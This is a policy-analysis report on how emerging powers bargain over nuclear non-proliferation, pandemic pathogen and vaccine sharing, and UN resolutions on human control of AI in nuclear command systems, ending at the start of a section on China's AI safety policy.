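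By then the draft placed few demands on the nuclear powers. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists cuts from the first version, including criticism of growing arsenals, a mention of no first use and a call for a successor to New START. The draft also lost its references to human control over nuclear weapons, which the General Assembly has debated separately. Flatoff and Kimball write that the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments. China had called for a no-first-use treaty in its opening speech, so its public position was more ambitious than the text it helped to shorten. But non-nuclear states defeated an American attempt to delete support for the test ban.

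*The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), an account by an observer who attended the conference, describes widespread indifference to the weakened draft, even among the NPT's traditional supporters. Brazil, South Africa, Mexico, Egypt, Ireland and New Zealand complained afterwards that the nuclear powers had shown too little flexibility. Indonesia coordinated the positions of 118 non-aligned states, and its foreign ministry said that members should not weaken earlier disarmament promises merely to secure an agreement (Bernama). India, which is not a party to the NPT, had no say in the outcome.

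The emerging powers agreed less about inspection. South Africa welcomed the growing number of countries with Additional Protocols and warned that nuclear-powered submarines raise "unique challenges". Brazil defended its submarine and its refusal to sign an Additional Protocol. China also objected to nuclear submarines, but directed its criticism at Australia's programme with Britain and the United States.

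South Africa and Brazil have little leverage over the nuclear powers. Either could threaten to leave the NPT, but leaving would endanger its own nuclear trade and weaken the rule that keeps its neighbours from building bombs. Refusing to sign the Additional Protocol does Brazil much less harm. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to accept regional inspection arrangements such as ABACC's in place of a protocol when members sell enrichment technology, so Brazil has few commercial reasons to sign before the next review conference in 2031.

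## Pandemics: the sharing of viruses, vaccines and warnings

In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to the World Health Organization (WHO), because foreign companies were using them to make vaccines that Indonesia could not afford. Emerging powers have bargained over pandemics similarly since then. They can supply the samples, genetic data and early warnings that other countries need, and they want a guaranteed share of the resulting vaccines and medicines in return. COVID-19 strengthened their case, though India, which makes many of the developing world's vaccines, stopped most exports when it ran short of doses at home.

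### Indonesia's refusal to share bird flu samples

National laboratories had been sending influenza samples to a WHO network free of charge since 1952. Reference laboratories in a few rich countries studied the samples and gave suitable viruses to vaccine manufacturers. By the end of 2006, H5N1 had infected at least 75 people in Indonesia and killed 58 of them. The country's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, then learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without asking her government.

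Indonesia had good reason to expect few doses of any vaccine made from the viruses it shared. A handful of mostly rich countries made nearly all the world's influenza vaccine, and several governments had already reserved doses for their own populations. Indonesia argued that the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, which recognises states' rights over their biological resources, gave it ownership of the viruses found on its territory. Critics replied that governments wrote the convention to protect nature and did not have deadly viruses in mind. New international health rules that took effect in June 2007 required governments to report dangerous outbreaks but did not clearly oblige them to hand over samples.

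Indonesia's refusal to share virus samples endangered everyone, including Indonesians. H5N1 rarely spread from person to person, but a mutation could have changed that, and scientists look for such mutations by comparing fresh samples. Tests and trial vaccines based on old samples might also have failed against a newer strain. Disease surveillance depends partly on its weakest contributor, and Indonesia was one of the countries where the virus was killing the most people. This gave it strong leverage, since nobody else could supply its strains.

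No H5N1 pandemic followed, so the gap did no known harm. The 2009 swine flu pandemic then supported Indonesia's complaint. Rich countries had ordered most of the vaccine in advance, and WHO delivered 78 million donated doses to 77 countries, largely after the worst had passed.

In May 2011 WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which countries share virus samples in return for benefits such as vaccines. Laboratories in WHO's network share viruses with each other under one standard contract, and a company that wants the material must sign another with WHO. A vaccine manufacturer must choose at least two commitments from a list that includes donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as the doses leave the factory, reserving at least 10% at affordable prices, and licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Companies that use the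 network also pay half its running costs, a share that came to $28 million a year. Like the Montreal Protocol's fund, the framework rewards participation, but most of the benefits are due only if a pandemic starts.

The framework covers only influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic, so it did not apply to COVID-19. Its contracts also depend on the transfer of a physical sample, but companies can increasingly design a vaccine from a published genetic sequence instead. No influenza pandemic has occurred since 2011, so nobody knows whether companies would deliver the promised doses, or whether the governments of the countries where they are made would allow their export.

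### China's warning and the search for the origin of COVID-19

Doctors in Wuhan, China, noticed a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases in late December 2019. The city's health authority published a notice on 31 December, and WHO asked China for details the next day. This was a marked improvement on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, which China had concealed for months. Foreign scientists could begin designing tests and vaccines as soon as they had the virus's genetic sequence in mid-January 2020.

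But China withheld some of the most useful information for weeks. At least one Chinese laboratory had decoded most of the genome by 27 December, but the sequence did not become public until 11 January, when a team in Shanghai released it without official permission. The authorities closed the team's laboratory the next day. Police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the disease, and officials did not publicly confirm that it was spreading between people until 20 January. Local officials may have hidden bad news from their superiors, which would fit Jones and Hameiri's account of a divided Chinese state. But the national health authority had itself ordered laboratories not to publish their findings.

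China became less cooperative when the subject changed from the outbreak to its cause. An international team that visited Wuhan in early 2021 could not obtain the raw data on the first patients. In July 2021 China rejected WHO's plan for a second study, which included audits of laboratories in the city. WHO's scientific advisers concluded in June 2025 that the available evidence favoured a jump from animals to people, but they could not rule out a laboratory accident. China had still not provided hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, full details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, or records of its laboratories' work and safety. China's refusal to share this information isn't strong evidence of an accident, since a government would also be embarrassed by an outbreak that began in a poorly regulated market.

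China had little to gain from an investigation that could only assign it more blame, and other governments did little to penalise it for refusing. Soon after Australia called for an independent inquiry in April 2020, China imposed tariffs of about 80% on Australian barley, though it attributed them to unfair pricing. The next government with an outbreak therefore has reason to report it but withhold records that might show who was at fault, especially if it suspects its own laboratory. Most emerging powers have less economic power than China to resist an inquiry, so they might give in sooner.

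### South Africa's report of Omicron

On 24 November 2021 South Africa told WHO about a heavily mutated variant of the COVID-19 virus, which scientists there and in Botswana had found in samples collected that month. South Africa announced the discovery publicly the next day, and WHO named the variant Omicron on 26 November. By then Britain had announced a ban on flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours. The European Union and the United States soon imposed travel restrictions too, and the American ones lasted until the end of December.

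The bans came too late to keep Omicron out. Dutch health officials later found it in a sample taken on 19 November, five days before South Africa's report. The restrictions also hurt South Africa's tourist industry at the start of its summer season and delayed supplies for the laboratories tracking the variant. Under international health rules, governments should avoid travel restrictions harsher than necessary, but there is no penalty for governments that impose them and no compensation for countries harmed by them.

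Unequal access to vaccines added to the resentment. *Africa demands equity Pathogen Benefit-Sharing (PABS) as Global Deal Closes up*, a report by Uganda's public broadcaster, UBC, says African scientists shared data on the Beta and Omicron variants within days, yet their countries were among the last to receive vaccines and treatments. Africa has 17% of the world's population but received less than 3% of COVID-19 vaccines, according to BMJ Global Health figures quoted by Talk Africa, a Kenyan news site.

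A hypothetical example shows how travel bans discourage prompt reporting. Suppose a country would lose $500 million to bans if it reported a variant immediately, but waiting two weeks would give a 60% chance that another country reports it first and suffers the bans instead. The expected cost of waiting is $200 million (0.4 × $500 million), so a government that considered only these costs would wait unless other countries offered it at least $300 million to report promptly.

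South Africa did not become more secretive, and its scientists reported two more Omicron variants the following spring. Many of them worked at universities and belonged to international research networks, so officials could not easily have kept a discovery quiet. Reporting may suffer more in countries where the government controls the laboratories, or where there are no laboratories that can find new variants. After what happened to South Africa in 2021, a finance minister could reasonably question whether such laboratories are worth paying for.

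### The patent waiver

In October 2020, before any large trial of a COVID-19 vaccine had reported results, India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization (WTO) to suspend many intellectual property rules during the pandemic. Their proposal covered patents, copyright, industrial designs and trade secrets for vaccines, treatments and tests. It would have allowed a company in any member country to make these products without the rights holder's permission. More than 60 governments eventually sponsored the proposal, and about 100 supported it.

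The two sponsors had different reasons to lead. India has a large generic drug industry that stood to gain orders. South Africans remembered their AIDS epidemic, when drug companies sued the government over a law intended to provide cheaper medicines and dropped the case only in 2001. Brazil had overridden the patent on an AIDS drug in 2007, and its interests had not changed much since, but under Jair Bolsonaro's government it initially opposed the waiver, along with the United States and the European Union.

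The United States reversed its position in May 2021 and supported a waiver for vaccines only, while the EU continued to argue that existing rules were flexible enough. WTO members adopted a much narrower decision in June 2022.

| | India and South Africa's proposal, 2020 | WTO decision, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Vaccines, treatments, tests and equipment | Vaccines |
| Rights affected | Patents, copyright, designs and trade secrets | Mainly patents |
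| Countries that could use it | All members | Developing countries, with those able to make vaccines encouraged to opt out |
| Duration | Until most of the world had immunity | Five years |

Governments could already override a patent in an emergency, but normally had to use most of the resulting products at home. The decision's main change was to remove that limit for COVID-19 vaccines, so that governments could export more of them. China supported the decision but promised not to use it. No country is known to have used it, and talks on extending it to treatments and tests ended in 2024 without agreement.

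Patents were probably not the main constraint on vaccines in 2021. The American company Moderna had promised in October 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, but no other company brought a copy to market while vaccines were scarce. Manufacturers also needed scarce ingredients, trained staff and detailed knowledge of the production process. A WHO-backed project in Cape Town reproduced Moderna's vaccine in small quantities by early 2022, but the work took months without the company's help. India's Serum Institute quickly made hundreds of millions of doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine because AstraZeneca had given it a licence and taught it the process.

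This evidence weakens the case for a patent waiver more than the case for sharing technology. India and South Africa's proposal covered trade secrets, but a government that suspends a company's right to sue still cannot make the company's engineers teach a competitor. Moderna's promise applied only during the pandemic, which gave other companies little reason to build a factory when they might be sued afterwards. Patents mattered more for pills, which are easier to copy than vaccines. Pfizer allowed other manufacturers to supply 95 countries with versions of its COVID-19 pill but left out Brazil.

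By June 2022 the vaccine shortage had ended. South Africa had asked suppliers to delay deliveries the week it reported Omicron, because it had more doses than people coming forward for them. The Serum Institute had stopped making its AstraZeneca vaccine in December 2021. Aspen, a South African company licensed to package and sell Johnson & Johnson's vaccine under its own brand, received no orders for it. Manufacturers in developing countries therefore need not only technology but also customers between pandemics, which a waiver cannot provide.

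### India's vaccine exports

India began giving away COVID-19 vaccines on 20 January 2021, four days after starting its own vaccination campaign. Bhutan and the Maldives received the first gifts. By the end of May, India had sent about 66 million doses to 95 countries.

| Type of supply, January to May 2021 | Doses (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts | 10.7 | 16% |
| Commercial sales | 35.8 | 54% |
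| COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme | 19.9 | 30% |

Almost all of these doses had left before April. In late March, as a second wave of infections began, India stopped most exports without announcing a formal ban. By early May it was recording about 400,000 new cases a day, and only about 2% of its people had received two doses. Few governments would have continued exporting in those conditions, and the United States had kept nearly all its production at home when its position was less desperate.

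India's decision left poorer countries badly short of vaccines because COVAX depended on one Indian manufacturer. In May 2021 UNICEF, the UN children's agency that delivered the vaccines, expected a shortfall of 190 million doses by the end of June, nearly ten times what India had sent to the scheme. India resumed exports in October 2021 and had supplied roughly 300 million doses by early 2023, but most came after the worst shortage. China, which had few infections at home in 2021, exported more than a billion doses that year and sold most of them.

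India's vaccine gifts served public health as well as its rivalry with China for influence in South Asia, but they were real help when rich countries were giving almost nothing. The episode also complicates India's position in later negotiations, because a rule reserving a fixed share of production for the rest of the world would apply to Indian factories too, even during a wave of deaths in India.

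### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. The United States took no part because it was leaving WHO. The agreement's central bargain extends the 2011 influenza exchange to other diseases. Countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and manufacturers would share the resulting products, "on an equal footing".

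In the World Health Assembly's *WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2025), governments left the details of pathogen access and benefit-sharing to an annex. Under the accompanying resolution, no country can sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts that annex. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*.

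A fixed share of production was one of developing countries' main requests, according to the Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025), a Geneva research bulletin. Under the text that WHO sent to the Assembly, each participating manufacturer must give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its production during a pandemic emergency. It must donate at least 10% of its production and reserve the rest of the 20% for WHO at affordable prices. WHO would distribute the products by health risk and need. *Implementation of the WHO Pandemic Agreement* estimates that if manufacturers produced 10 billion vaccine doses, WHO would receive about 2 billion, half of them free.

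That example assumes that every manufacturer takes part. If companies making only 60% of the doses signed contracts, WHO would receive 1.2 billion, 600 million of them as donations. The agreement leaves the definition of a participating manufacturer to the annex, so how negotiators define the term could matter as much as the percentage.

Technology transfer was the last point in dispute before the agreement was adopted. Countries with large drug industries refused compulsory transfers, and Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that a promise of transfers on "mutually agreed" terms appeared to resolve the dispute. The agreement thus mainly encourages what India and South Africa had demanded in 2020. Developing countries have tried to use the annex to regain some of what they lost.

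| Benefit | Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | Developing countries' proposals for the annex |
|---|---|---|
| Products in a pandemic emergency | Target of 20% of production, with at least 10% donated | The same percentages |
| Products in a lesser international emergency | Access to be arranged, with no percentage | At least 20% of production reserved |
| Money | Annual contributions, with no amount | A percentage of sales revenue, still to be decided |
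| Licences for manufacturers in developing countries | One of several options | Required in an emergency |

The second row may matter most in practice, because international emergencies are more common than pandemics. Third World Network complains that the negotiators' drafts have left out the proposed 20% and only repeated the agreement's general wording. Most of the other proposals come from the Group for Equity's *Outline & Key Elements for Annex*. The group has 33 members, including Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa (Buder 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*).

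### What the five governments want

Indonesia speaks for the group and still makes the argument it made in 2007, though it now asks for rules instead of withholding samples. At the September 2026 talks, the EU complained that the demand for binding contracts was a "transactional approach". Indonesia defended the demand, replying that there was "nothing unusual" about wanting to know what each side had committed to (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). Indonesia also wants production spread across more regions. It called for licences for manufacturers in developing countries when talks on the first draft opened, according to Health Policy Watch's *Countries Criticise ‘Inadequate’ Pathogen-Sharing Draft Annex at Start of Text-Based Talks*.

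India has gone further. It told negotiators that it could neither agree to the annex nor ratify the Pandemic Agreement unless the annex included the contracts' full text, according to unnamed sources quoted by Third World Network. India said it needed the text for consultations at home. That could be a negotiating tactic of the kind Putnam described, but Indian companies would also have to sign such contracts, so the government has a real reason to ask what they contain. The Group for Equity's outline would oblige governments to help manufacturers export vaccines in an emergency, a duty that would have been hard to reconcile with India's conduct in March 2021.

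South Africa also belongs to the Africa Group. According to Talk Africa, South Africa and Namibia led the African states that rejected a draft annex in March 2026. The Africa Group accepts the agreed percentages but wants "strict time limits" for distributing the products, so that donated vaccines don't again arrive after the worst of a pandemic has passed. Under its plan for the system, known as the federated model, countries would keep control of the samples and raw data they provide. A manufacturer would have to accept terms for using the data and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before gaining access.

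China has similar views on sovereignty but different priorities. In its submission, China asks for a narrow list of pathogens and wants laboratories to receive high-risk genetic data only after a review. Such controls could stop someone from using a sequence to make a weapon, but they could also give a government grounds to delay releasing sequences, as China did in January 2020. China also wants the country that provided a pathogen to receive benefits, including priority access to the resulting products. This conflicts with the agreement's rule that WHO should distribute products by risk and need, and it would favour large countries where many outbreaks begin over small countries affected by outbreaks that began elsewhere.

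Another Chinese proposal would make a manufacturer's terms of participation depend on whether its home country has joined the agreement. This would most obviously affect American companies. If they valued access to the system, they might press Washington to join, much as trade restrictions gave countries a reason to join the ozone treaty. But companies that could get the same sequences elsewhere would have no reason to press Washington, and WHO would lose its claim on their vaccines.

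Brazil belongs to the Group for Equity but also co-chairs the negotiations through its ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes, so it has to look for terms the EU can accept. Patnaik (2026), in *Global Health Negotiations Proceed in the Backdrop of Elections at the WHO*, expects Nunes to stay in the post after Lula's recent election victory. Brazil's public institutes make vaccines, so the country has an interest in both technology transfer and workable obligations for manufacturers.

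### The dispute over contracts

The EU and other industrial countries object to contracts that would apply in full from the earliest stage of research. They argue that these could slow science, burden small companies and drive users to sources outside the system. The objection is reasonable for universities, which often have no products to share. EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, has published a proposal under which non-profit bodies would not be expected to sign contracts. But a university can pass its discovery to a company, so an exemption would need to include terms that bind the next user. The influenza framework is a partial precedent, because its requirements are lighter for research institutions than for vaccine manufacturers.

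The Africa Group's model and the EU's rival "hybrid" model both include legally binding contracts, according to Buder, so the two sides are closer than Cullinan's description of the EU as opposed to standard contracts suggests. The EU would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with different levels of access, and it resists putting a single full contract for all users in the annex. More than 80 countries, mainly from the Africa Group and the Group for Equity, had submitted draft standard contracts by December 2025.

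Developing countries may be insisting on settling the contracts now because they have leverage. Evaborhene (2026), in *Africa's Critical Role in Shaping and Implementing the Pandemic Agreement's PABS Annex*, argues that Africa's early scientific contributions, growing manufacturing capacity and coordinated diplomacy give it an unusually strong position. But that position is easy to lose, because a country cannot take back a sequence once it is public. Withholding one would also endanger the country's own people, as Indonesia's refusal did. According to Cullinan's *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026), Pakistan responded at the November talks to the argument that companies can get sequences anyway. Pakistan said that finding data somewhere was not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access, and that countries would share faster if they could see what they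 got in return.

Negotiators missed their first deadline in May 2026, and the Assembly gave them another year. It also widened their task to include legally binding contracts, which makes it harder for the EU to leave benefits to voluntary promises. In September they still disagreed on which pathogens the system should cover, though *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported that their positions were converging. The November round ended on the 13th without an annex. Governments renewed their promise to finish in time for the Assembly of May 2027, which will also elect WHO's next leader (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

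## How emerging powers voted at the UN on nuclear and military AI risks

In December 2025 most emerging powers voted for a UN resolution demanding that humans keep control of nuclear weapons as armed forces adopt AI. China, India and Türkiye abstained, and Argentina voted against. Almost no state that has nuclear weapons, or relies on an ally's for protection, supported the resolution, so the vote reflects the old dispute over nuclear weapons more than attitudes to AI. Most of the states in favour had no nuclear weapons and gave up nothing by voting yes, so their votes are poor evidence that they would accept a limit that required a sacrifice.

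### What resolution 80/23 demands

A nuclear command, control and communications system is the network of sensors, computers, links and procedures that a government uses to detect an attack, decide how to respond and send orders to its forces. AI could sort the warning data or suggest a response. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes several ways this could go wrong. Little real data exists to train such a system, so a model that does well in simulations might misread an actual crisis. An enemy could corrupt the training data so that the model ignores certain threats. Faster analysis could also leave leaders less time to think, and officers under pressure might trust a recommendation because it looks more objective than a colleague's.

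The UN General Assembly passed resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, on 1 December 2025. Its first operative paragraph demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI until nuclear weapons are eliminated. The second urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies stating that AI will not "autonomously initiate decisions" to use the weapons. The third calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and the last puts the subject on the following year's agenda.

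The resolution is not legally binding and has no inspections, deadlines or penalties. Governments may choose whether to share how they carry out their policies, and may withhold anything that would harm national security. In UN usage "nuclear-weapon States" usually means the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, so the request to publish a policy may not apply to India or Pakistan. When Mexico presented the draft, it assured other governments that the text would need no money and create no new mechanism or process, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

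Mexico led the resolution on behalf of Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. All six belong to the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. Other countries tested nuclear weapons in Kazakhstan and Kiribati during the Cold War. Ten more states co-sponsored the draft, including Brazil and Indonesia.

### How the emerging powers voted

The Assembly adopted the resolution 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. A month earlier its First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member, had approved the same text 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) gives each state's vote in the committee. The table covers the sixteen states on at least one of the lists of emerging powers compared earlier.

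| Committee vote on 80/23 | States |
|---|---|
| In favour | Brazil, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Mexico, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Thailand, United Arab Emirates |
| Abstained | China, India, Türkiye |
| Against | Argentina, Russia |

The BRICS therefore voted in all three ways on a subject that affects every member's safety.

Argentina's vote is the hardest to explain, because the country has no nuclear weapons and no ally that has promised to defend it with them. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a disarmament group's tally, does not list Argentina among the states that explained their votes. The most likely reason for the vote is President Milei's alignment with the United States. In the same session, Argentina, Israel and the United States were the only countries to oppose a text on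 a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East. But Argentina does not always vote with the United States. It voted for a resolution against an arms race in space that only Israel and the United States opposed.

### Why states abstained or voted against

None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. Russia, which gave the fullest explanation before the committee vote, argued that nuclear-armed states should first discuss the matter among themselves, as part of wider talks on strategic stability. It also called the resolution premature because governments had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant. That complaint is fair, since the resolution defines neither term. But governments could have worked on definitions under its third paragraph, so the missing definitions were a weak reason to reject the whole text.

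According to RSIS, France, Britain and the United States objected that the text left out the possible benefits of AI in nuclear command systems, and China's reasoning was similar. Australia also wanted more about AI's possible benefits, but voted in favour because it thought the resolution sent a useful signal about human control.

Pakistan complained that the resolution covered too few of AI's dangers to nuclear stability, and that it overlooked differences in how nuclear-armed states run their systems and what they disclose. Its votes on individual paragraphs fit the second complaint better than the first. Pakistan supported the paragraph warning that AI can malfunction, "hallucinate" or mislead its users, but abstained on the one that put the subject on the next year's agenda. It seems to have accepted the technical warning but resisted further UN discussion of its command system.

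India abstained on both of those paragraphs and on the resolution as a whole. In its statement before the vote, which dealt with other nuclear texts, India argued that the morality of nuclear weapons had to be considered alongside each state's responsibility for its own security, and that disarmament should come through a global agreement that treated all states alike. It also said its standing as a nuclear-weapon state was not "a status for others to grant". If India applied the same reasoning to AI, it had little reason to support a text written mainly by members of a prohibition treaty it rejects.

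Some American allies were more willing than Pakistan to continue the discussion. Belgium, Canada and Japan abstained on the resolution but voted to put it on the next agenda. China and Türkiye abstained on both votes.

### China's 2024 statement with the United States

China's abstention on Resolution 80/23 seems inconsistent with what it had said a year earlier. On 16 November 2024, President Xi Jinping and US President Joe Biden affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The resolution quotes those words approvingly and urges other governments to make similar declarations.

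The 2024 statement, however, covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, while the resolution covers the whole command system. Suppose an AI system sorted radar signals, concluded that an attack was under way and recommended a response, and a leader then had five minutes to approve it. This would satisfy the wording of the 2024 statement because a human made the decision, but it might not satisfy the resolution, which also requires human control and oversight of the systems that produced the warning.

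The resolution also urges China to publish a policy and describe how the policy is carried out, a kind of openness China has long resisted. In the same committee meeting, China said it would oppose parts of a Japanese text on nuclear disarmament, arguing that transparency measures should be voluntary and depend on each country's conditions rather than become uniform standards. China could therefore sincerely want a human to make the final decision and still reject the rest of the resolution.

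The United States had made the same statement in 2024 but, after a change of government, voted against the resolution. A bilateral statement is easier to accept than a UN text because the two sides can choose the wording and do not have to answer to 190 other governments. But the 2024 statement has no means of verification either. It shows what the two leaders were willing to say in public, but not how their countries have designed their command systems.

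### Nuclear weapons, alliances or income

Three explanations for the vote can be tested against the committee record: whether a state has nuclear weapons, whether an ally protects it with them, and how rich it is. In the table, "protected allies" are the 29 NATO members without their own nuclear weapons, plus Australia, Japan, South Korea and Belarus.

| Group | In favour | Abstained | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
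| Nuclear-armed states (9) | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Protected allies (33) | 1 | 32 | 0 |
| All other states that voted (125) | 114 | 9 | 2 |

All nine nuclear-armed states withheld their support, but they account for only 9 of the 52 abstentions and votes against. Every ally they protect except Australia also withheld support, bringing the total to 41. Türkiye voted like the rest of NATO, so its abstention is weak evidence of its views on AI.

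Alliances don't explain every vote. Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan both voted for the resolution, although they belong to a Russian-led military alliance. Counting them as protected allies would raise support among those allies from 1 of 33 to 3 of 35, still far below the level among other states.

Income predicts the votes much less well. Rich countries such as Switzerland, Singapore and Qatar voted in favour, while India and Pakistan abstained and Burundi, one of the world's poorest countries, voted against. European Union members are fairly similar in wealth, yet the four outside NATO (Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta) all voted in favour and none of the other 23 did.

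This makes the vote resemble earlier disputes over nuclear disarmament. On the same day in December, the Assembly voted 119 to 45, with 12 abstentions, to back the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The AI resolution had almost the same support but 36 fewer opponents and 32 more abstentions. Many American allies that reject the prohibition treaty were probably willing to let a milder text pass. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian research institute, also finds that the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states limits what the resolution can achieve.

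### Votes on other military risks

Governments split differently in votes on related subjects. The first two results in the table are from the Assembly in December 2025, and the third is from the First Committee in November 2024.

| Resolution | For–against–abstaining | Votes against | Abstainers included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80/58, military AI | 167–5–5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Argentina, Iran, Saudi Arabia |
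| 80/57, autonomous weapons | 164–6–7 | The same five and Belarus | Argentina, China, Iran, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye |
| 79/238, panel on the effects of nuclear war | 144–3–30 | France, Russia, United Kingdom | India, Pakistan |

The Netherlands and South Korea led Resolution 80/58, which arranged three days of informal talks on military AI in 2026. NATO membership made almost no difference to how states voted, and the United States was the only member to oppose the resolution or abstain. Alliances therefore seem to affect votes on the nuclear weapons that protect a state much more than votes on military AI in general.

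In 2025, Resolution 80/57 addressed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. It urged the members of a treaty on conventional weapons to finish the elements of a possible agreement, with a view to future negotiations. Türkiye abstained, perhaps because it is a major exporter of armed drones and has a commercial stake in any limits. India had voted against the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 but neither opposed this one nor abstained. One possible reason is that the resolution left the work with the treaty's members in Geneva, who decide by consensus, so India can block a result it dislikes.

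Saudi Arabia and Iran supported the resolution on AI in nuclear command systems but abstained on the other two AI texts. Neither country has nuclear weapons, but both have armed forces that could use AI and autonomous weapons. Self-interest would explain these votes, since both governments backed limits on other countries' weapons but abstained on limits that might one day apply to their own.

Ireland and New Zealand proposed the panel on nuclear war, a group of 21 scientists who are to report in 2027 on the physical and social effects of such a war, from the local to the global scale. China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote in favour. The panel's study does not require China to disclose anything about its own forces, whereas resolution 80/23 urges China to publish a policy. China's two votes are therefore consistent with supporting discussion of nuclear danger while resisting scrutiny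 of its arsenal.

### Votes and talks in autumn 2026

Support for action on autonomous weapons has stayed about the same. *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, appears to describe a committee vote in October 2026. The total was 164 votes in December 2025.

More than 160 governments had supported the work at the UN, but the Geneva talks required consensus, so a few arms producers could still decide how far it went. According to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the talks ended in November 2026 with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, but Russia's opposition had weakened that commitment. CNA's report under the same headline adds that the United States also resisted, and that the agreement left open whether any future rules would bind governments.

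A vote on civilian AI drew much more opposition. On 25 November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a draft on AI governance by 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the text would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI, and that the United States and the EU objected. Russia introduced the draft, according to Mills's *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (2026).

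Fifty-seven states opposed a text about where to discuss civilian AI, while only nine had opposed a demand for human control of nuclear weapons. The sponsor may explain part of the difference. In December 2025 a resolution against an arms race in space, led by Egypt and Sri Lanka, passed by 177 to 2. A Russian resolution against being the first to place weapons in space passed by only 123 to 52. The two texts differ, so the sponsor may not explain the whole gap, but votes on Russian drafts reflect attitudes to Russia as well as to the subject.

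### Why a yes vote is weak evidence

Indonesia and Nigeria can comply with resolution 80/23 without changing anything, because neither has a nuclear command system. Both could therefore vote for it whether or not they would accept inspections of their own data centres or limits on their own armed forces.

Such a vote provides little information about a state's willingness to accept a burdensome treaty on military AI. Suppose 30% of non-nuclear states would accept one. If 95% of the willing states and 90% of the unwilling ones vote for a resolution that places no burden on them, a yes vote raises the probability that a particular state is willing from 30% to only about 31%. A yes from China or India would have been far more informative, because the resolution's requests apply to countries with nuclear weapons.

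For the same reason, abstentions and votes against can tell us more than votes in favour. RSIS suggests that the nuclear powers wanted to prevent a non-binding text from creating expectations about their behaviour. If so, they saw a drawback in the resolution even though nobody could enforce it. Those expectations are also the best argument for passing such texts, since a government that has voted for human control may find it awkward to abandon the principle later.

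Any emerging power could quickly reverse its vote after an election, though, as the United States did on military AI. It supported a resolution in 2024 and opposed a similar one in 2025, after a new president had taken office, even though the risks had not shrunk. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation's fear of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance.

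Sponsoring a resolution is somewhat better evidence of a government's priorities than voting for one, because it takes more work. Mexico began consulting other governments on its draft in July 2025, three months before the committee voted. Brazil and Norway spent years building support for their UN expert group on verifying disarmament. Even so, Brazil told the committee that the group would first meet in 2027, so that it would add nothing to the UN's 2026 budget. India joined Russia and the United States in voting against two paragraphs of Brazil and Norway's resolution, although it says it wants a world verifiably free of nuclear weapons.

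## China's policy on the risks of advanced AI

Chinese leaders have called since 2023 for humans to keep control of AI, and in November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal published a warning that AI might threaten human survival. Yet China's binding rules deal mainly with what AI systems show to the public. The international organisation China founded in 2026 offers training and technology but has no evident power to limit anyone. China's understandings with the United States include no way to check compliance. Observers therefore disagree about whether China would accept real limits on its own companies or is using safety diplomacy mainly to gain influence and catch up.

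### Growth, control and influence

China's leaders see AI as a source of growth, a possible threat to the Party's authority and a way to win friends abroad. In 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target of more than 90% adoption for AI agents and smart devices by 2030. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, regards China's AI race as inseparable from the Party's need to preserve its control. The government has its own reasons to regulate AI, because a chatbot that answers political questions freely would worry Chinese officials even if it posed no danger to the rest of the world.

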